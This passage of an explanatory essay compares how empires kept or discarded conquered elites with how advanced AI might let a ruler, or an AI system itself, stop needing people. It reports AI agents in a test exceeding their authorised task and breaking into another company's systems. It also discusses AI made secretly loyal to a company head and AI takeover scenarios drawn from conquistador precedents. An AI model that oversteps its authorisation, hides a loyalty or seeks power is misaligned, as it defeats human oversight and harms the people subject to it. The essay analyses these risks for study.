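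### Rights that outlasted the ruler's need

Rulers did not always drop elites they could manage without, and some old privileges survived for centuries. Tlaxcala, an indigenous state that had helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs, was exempt from the encomienda. Its nobles ran a town council and repeatedly petitioned the king to respect their privileges, long after the crown had stopped needing their soldiers.

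The German-speaking nobles of the Baltic provinces are an even better example. Peter the Great conquered Estonia and Livonia, in what are now Estonia and Latvia, from Sweden in 1710. He was still at war and wanted the nobles' support, so he confirmed their privileges. They kept their assemblies, courts and Lutheran church, and their power over Estonian and Latvian serfs.

Russia's rulers could revoke these rights. Catherine the Great replaced many of the nobles' institutions in the 1780s, but her son Paul restored them in 1796. Alexander III refused to confirm the privileges after he became tsar in 1881, and his government replaced the nobles' courts and police by the end of the decade. By then the arrangement had lasted for most of 170 years, and the nobles still had their estates and assemblies.

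The tsars probably had reasons beyond legal rights to keep the Baltic nobles in place. The Baltic provinces supplied Russia with many well-educated officers and officials, so the nobles remained useful even after the tsars could have governed the provinces without them. A purge would also have alarmed many of the people who ran the army and the court.

### Hired agents and full members

The Baltic nobles had become part of the group that ruled Russia. Michael Barclay de Tolly, from a Baltic German family, was the Russian minister of war when Napoleon invaded in 1812 and commanded the largest Russian army. In British India, by contrast, even a loyal prince could not have become viceroy.

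Conquered elites can therefore be hired agents or full members of the ruling group. A *hired agent* has his place because he provides a service, such as collecting taxes or keeping a district quiet, and he is in danger as soon as the ruler finds a cheaper way to get it. A *full member* helps decide who holds office and what rights they have, so a ruler who wants to remove full members as a group has to fight part of his own government.

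High rank does not make someone a full member of the ruling group. Shams al-Din Juvaini was chief minister of Mongol Iran, but a new khan could still have him executed. Hereditary position isn't enough either. Indian princes passed on their thrones but had no vote on what the British did with them. The aristocrats of Northern Wei came closer to full membership when they gained posts that controlled appointments.

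Rome went furthest in sharing power with provincials. Septimius Severus, who became emperor in AD 193, came from Lepcis Magna, in what is now Libya, and his father's family was probably of local Punic descent. By then, Italians could no longer have chosen to rule without provincials, because provincials held the throne and most Senate seats.

Most of the replaced intermediaries in this section were hired agents. That fits the idea that membership protects an elite, but rulers may grant full membership mainly to people who would be hard to remove anyway. Peter the Great made his promises to the Baltic nobles during a war, and a ruler with no serious enemies would have had less reason to make them.

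Full membership also does little for the rest of the conquered population. The Baltic nobles descended largely from earlier German conquerors, and most Estonians and Latvians were their serfs until the 1810s. After Estonia and Latvia became independent from Russia, their governments took most of the nobles' land.

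## Would advanced AI remove the reasons for inclusion?

Advanced AI might give a ruler cheaper substitutes, all at once, for almost every kind of agent that past empires hired, such as Roman town councillors, Persian accountants and Indian princes.

The analogy between empires and AI has two readings. In the first, a small group of people controls powerful AI, and everyone else is in the position of the conquered. In the second, AI systems hold the power themselves, and all people are in that position. The first reading needs less speculation because both sides are human, as they were in every empire.

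Few writers have applied the history of conquered elites to either. In August 2026 the historian William Dalrymple compared big technology companies with the East India Company in the *New York Times*. According to Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*, he thinks governments still have the tools to break up such power but lack the nerve. Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) reports that Allison Stanger similarly compared the Company's gradual takeover of India with the rapid spread of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, through American public life. Both comparisons are mainly about how private interests acquire the powers of a state, not why the Company then left so many princes on their thrones.

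### The argument that rulers could stop needing people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They point out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, which spreads power through society. AI systems that could do all their jobs might be loyal to a single person. He could then break a strike with AI workers, and later replace even the allies who had helped him seize power.

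One of their scenarios shows how this could start without anyone planning a coup. During a confrontation with a rival country, a government hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. As a result, the robots will sometimes carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

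The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as planning and weapons design, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that this was far beyond the AI of 2025, but note that many researchers and industry leaders found it plausible within five or ten years. They carefully describe what such AI would make possible, but they can't show that anyone will build it or use it this way.

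*Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar case and adds an economic argument. Governments have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, because healthier and happier people are more productive, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies provided nearly all of a government's revenue, it would lose much of this motive. Leaders would also have fewer people to persuade. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that needing so many people's cooperation limits how extreme a project can be, and that she expects this limit to disappear.

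80,000 Hours also gives several reasons why power might stay spread out:

- AI that improves AI might not lead to runaway progress, or the progress might soon fizzle out, so that slower developers catch up.
- Competition might give ordinary customers access to very good systems.
- New methods might make it cheaper to build leading systems, so that more companies can do so.
- AI might make direct democracy and open government easier.

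*All Watched Over* (2026) is more pessimistic about competition, because AI systems have been getting bigger and more expensive, and only a few organisations can afford the largest. Much probably depends on how far the best systems get ahead of the ones everyone else can use.

Concentrated power also does not have to lead to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. The argument about dependence offers one reason why nobody could, since strikes and refusals only work against someone who needs the people taking part.

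### Local knowledge and taxes

Conquerors relied on village headmen because outsiders couldn't tell whose harvest had been good. Modern states had solved much of this problem before AI. Employers and banks now report many people's incomes to the tax office, so officials don't need a landlord to vouch for them. AI could help officials check far more of these records and find inconsistencies.

AI helps much less where people trade in cash or never registered their land, because software can't analyse records that don't exist. Somebody also has to collect the money and settle disputes. Government forces in eastern Congo still left most local administration to chiefs after years in control, so better information may not be enough to make a ruler govern directly.

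More radically, the ruler might stop needing taxpayers. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, compares a government funded by AI revenue with one funded by oil. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't depend on their work.

A ruler who doesn't need citizens' taxes may still pay citizens to stay quiet. The rulers of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent a great deal of oil money on subsidies and public jobs for citizens. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced more than $100 billion in new spending. But he had reason to fear an uprising and needed human soldiers to stop one. If AI removed both the threat of an uprising and the need for human soldiers, the oil states would be a less reassuring precedent.

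### Soldiers and workers

A ruler with reliable military robots wouldn't have to worry that his army would join the rebels, as Sindhia's did at Gwalior. He might not need many. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

The evidence that AI could replace soldiers and workers is much stronger for office work than for physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots can replace soldiers or farmhands only if they can do the work, and Forethought accepts that they need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

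Forecasts vary widely. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but when asked about automating all human occupations, the date was 2116. The two questions are not identical, but the 69-year gap is a good reason not to rely heavily on either date.

Automated armies can also change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyber-attack could let an enemy disable a country's weapons or take control of them. A ruler who replaces a hundred garrisons with machines has fewer commanders to fear but is much more vulnerable to anyone who can break into the control system.

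### Legitimacy

A ruler needs less force if people think he has a right to rule. Conquerors often borrowed this legitimacy from the old elite, as Ivan IV did when he put a descendant of Genghis Khan on his throne. People who worry about AI and power expect rulers to use AI for persuasion and propaganda instead.

Hadshar describes how this might look in the United States. Elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best payments. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what the country invests in. Voters keep their formal status but lose most of their influence, rather like Semeon Bekbulatovich.

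This scenario is speculative. Hadshar concedes that people might come to distrust AI so much that they stop using it, although she expects the volume of information to force them to rely on it. It would also be much easier to persuade voters to accept a comfortable arrangement than a ruler they hate.

If the ruler doesn't need people's cooperation, their opinion of him matters less. Some scholars cited in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) see authoritarian institutions as tools for appeasing the ruling elite as well as repressing citizens. A ruler who had replaced that elite with AI would have one less reason to keep a parliament or a party.

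### Revolt

AI surveillance might identify hidden bomb-makers like those American troops struggled to find in Iraq. If it also made revolts cheap to suppress, it would shrink one of the three advantages that justified the elite's share in the worked example, and cheap AI officials would shrink the other two.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will instead make authoritarian states less secure. Laws rely on the threat of punishment, which may not work on an autonomous AI agent. Foreign governments and others could use such agents against the regime, and the regime's own systems might develop in ways it can't control. The regime would also face many angry people who no longer have jobs.

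The point about AI agents is stronger than the point about angry citizens, because the citizens would need some way to hurt the regime. They might find one with outside help, as the English rebels did when the Danish fleet arrived in 1069. Hadshar makes the related point that earlier dictatorships fell to outside rivals. Nazi Germany lost to foreign armies, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that were run differently. If one government ruled the whole world, it would have no such rivals.

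### AI administrators are agents too

A ruler who replaces officials with AI still has to get the AI to do what he wants. This is the principal-agent problem again, and nobody has solved it for AI. In August 2026, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a separate investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described how AI agents in a test exceeded their authorised task and broke into another company's systems.

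AI agents don't want estates for their sons, so they may be less likely than human governors to steal or rebel for the usual reasons. But copies of the same system may all fail together. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a ruler has 1,000 human governors, and each has an independent 1% chance of turning against him in any year. He should expect about ten revolts a year and can use the other governors to put them down. If he replaces them with 1,000 copies of one AI system that has a 1% chance each year of turning against him as a whole, most years will be peaceful, but about once a century all 1,000 will rebel at once.

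He might therefore keep some human officers, or buy AI from several developers. That would be a reason to include some people, but probably only a few, and he would choose them himself.

The people who build and check the systems would have more bargaining power. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to him, and that those systems could pass this loyalty on to the next generation they help design. A president who bought an AI army might find that it obeyed someone else. Ottoman sultans had a similar problem with the janissaries.

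A ruler could try to escape this dependence by having AI check other AI, but that would help only if at least some of the checkers were already trustworthy. Forethought thinks a ruler might eventually manage without even his closest human allies, and may be right. But until he was sure he could, the technicians would be valuable to him, and he would have good reason to include them in the ruling group.

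### Allies on the way to power

A ruler who will eventually need nobody may still need allies to reach that position. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used European conquests of the early 1500s to argue that an AI takeover might not need godlike technology. He was writing about an AI system as the conqueror, but his argument applies at least as well to people who control one.

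In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as a diplomatic process. The conqueror defeats some rivals, persuades others to join him, and uses his new allies in the next fight. The Spanish had better weapons and armour, but Kokotajlo thinks people exaggerate the difference. Many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and Cortés and his men were nearly wiped out several times.

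According to one commenter on the talk, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army while he was still fighting the Aztecs. Another commenter points out that the indigenous peoples were often hostile to each other and sought allies of their own. After the conquest, the Spanish didn't speak the local languages, so they worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour.

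An organisation with the best AI might likewise start by making deals. Hadshar expects something like this, where AI-powered organisations give other powerful people what they want if they agree not to interfere. Current officials and business leaders would then have leverage for a while.

How long allies remained included would depend on what they got in return. Tlaxcala kept its privileges for centuries, but many encomenderos lost theirs much sooner. Hadshar suggests that AI systems might one day enforce agreements permanently, which would help only allies who got such an agreement while they still had something to offer.

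Kokotajlo's cases are weak evidence on their own. He says that he isn't a historian and that his examples don't prove anything about AI. He also started with two conquerors he already knew had been extremely successful. When asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

### Would sharing become cheap?

Conquerors usually gave an elite a share because they got something in return. Some people hope AI will make its owners so rich that they will share with everyone simply because it costs them almost nothing.

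Suppose a ruler would give up at most 0.1% of his income to keep everyone else comfortable. He refuses if this costs 20% of his income, but agrees if AI makes him so rich that it costs 0.001%, even though he is no kinder than before. At that level of wealth, a very slight preference for other people's comfort would be enough to give ordinary people a good life.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, disputes the related argument that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He replies that the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of $170 billion, roughly the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but his wealth alone is no reason to expect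 that he would want to.

This reply is correct, but it is a weaker objection to the hope that people would share, because Yudkowsky was writing about AI systems that don't care about people. Someone who would have to give up very little may agree to share, but only if they care about others at least a little. Most people do, so the argument that sharing would mean giving up very little is much stronger for a human ruler.

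Relying on a ruler's generosity still has several weaknesses. If several people control powerful AI and compete with each other, whoever spends the least on everyone else has more left for the competition. Someone who controls powerful AI may also want something that other people have, as American settlers wanted Cherokee land. And a ruler can stop sharing at any time, as independent India did when it abolished its former princes' incomes. People who live on a ruler's generosity may be comfortable, but they have even less security than a hired agent, who at least provides a service.

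### Would secure power make a ruler kinder?

Some people in online debates about AI argue that complete security would improve a ruler's character. They say that most people wish others well, and that rulers have mostly done terrible things out of greed, fear or ignorance. King Leopold II of Belgium wanted rubber from the Congo. Other rulers killed rivals who might have killed them. Some leaders were badly misinformed. One Soviet regional party chief, for example, promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years.

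On this view, someone with unlimited wealth, no rivals and an honest AI adviser would have none of these problems, and would have time to reflect and gradually become a better person. One supporter of the argument still puts the chance of a horrific outcome at 1–10%. He thinks the main alternative, giving everyone AI that can invent new weapons, would be more dangerous, though he would prefer to avoid both.

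There are several good objections. Rulers often prefer flattery to honest advice, and this one could order his AI to flatter him. Before he became secure, he would have to win a struggle for power, which is likely to favour ruthless people. Even a well-meaning ruler might force his religion or ideology on everyone else, and nobody could make him stop. Leopold also ruled the Belgians much better than the Congolese, perhaps more because of how much power he had over each than because of his character.

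There is some historical evidence both for and against the idea that insecurity makes rulers cruel. William I treated the English much more harshly after they kept rebelling, which fits the idea. But many of the Indian princes became more autocratic when viceroys left them alone, even though British troops protected them from their subjects.

The princes were never completely secure, because the British could depose them. No one else has been either, so nobody can test the argument directly. Acting on it would require everyone else to give up their bargaining power and trust an untested theory of human nature, which seems like a bad choice if there is any alternative.

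### AI systems facing people

In the second reading, the conqueror is an AI system pursuing its own aims. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, argues from imperial history that such a system is dangerous. Its examples include the Norman conquest, Cortés, the colonisation of Australia, the East India Company and the Manchu conquest of China. In each, a group with better technology, organisation or timing took over a larger society.

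The examples make it easier to believe that a system could gain control without starting with most of the world's resources. But the essay includes only successful takeovers, and several of the conquerors kept local elites. The Manchus bound Chinese elites to their new dynasty, and the Company kept hundreds of princes. The examples therefore don't show that people would lose everything if AI took control. But the Manchus and the Company needed local help, and it is disputed whether an AI system would need human help.

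At first, advanced AI would probably still need people, who run the power stations, make the computer chips and repair the machines. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that the classic arguments for an AI takeover rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If it couldn't, its choice between seeking power and cooperating would be much more complicated. An AI in that position might have reason to bargain, as the Northern Wei did with aristocrats it could not easily overpower.

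Later, people might hope to trade with AI even if it could do everything better than they could, because of what economists call *comparative advantage*. Yudkowsky gives an example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both more efficiently than Sylvania. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45 hours.

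Yudkowsky points out that this example doesn't let Freedonia take Sylvania's land. Comparative advantage shows that trade can be better than no trade, but not that it is better for the stronger side than dispossession, which Native Americans suffered. An AI system that wanted the energy and land that people use might face the same choice.

Imperial history is also a poorer guide here because conquerors and conquered elites were all human. They could intermarry, convert and learn each other's languages, and Rome eventually had emperors from the provinces. It is hard to say what full membership would mean for people in a society run by AI. But people are building these systems and can try to make them care about human beings before they become powerful, whereas no conquered elite had a similar chance to shape its conqueror.
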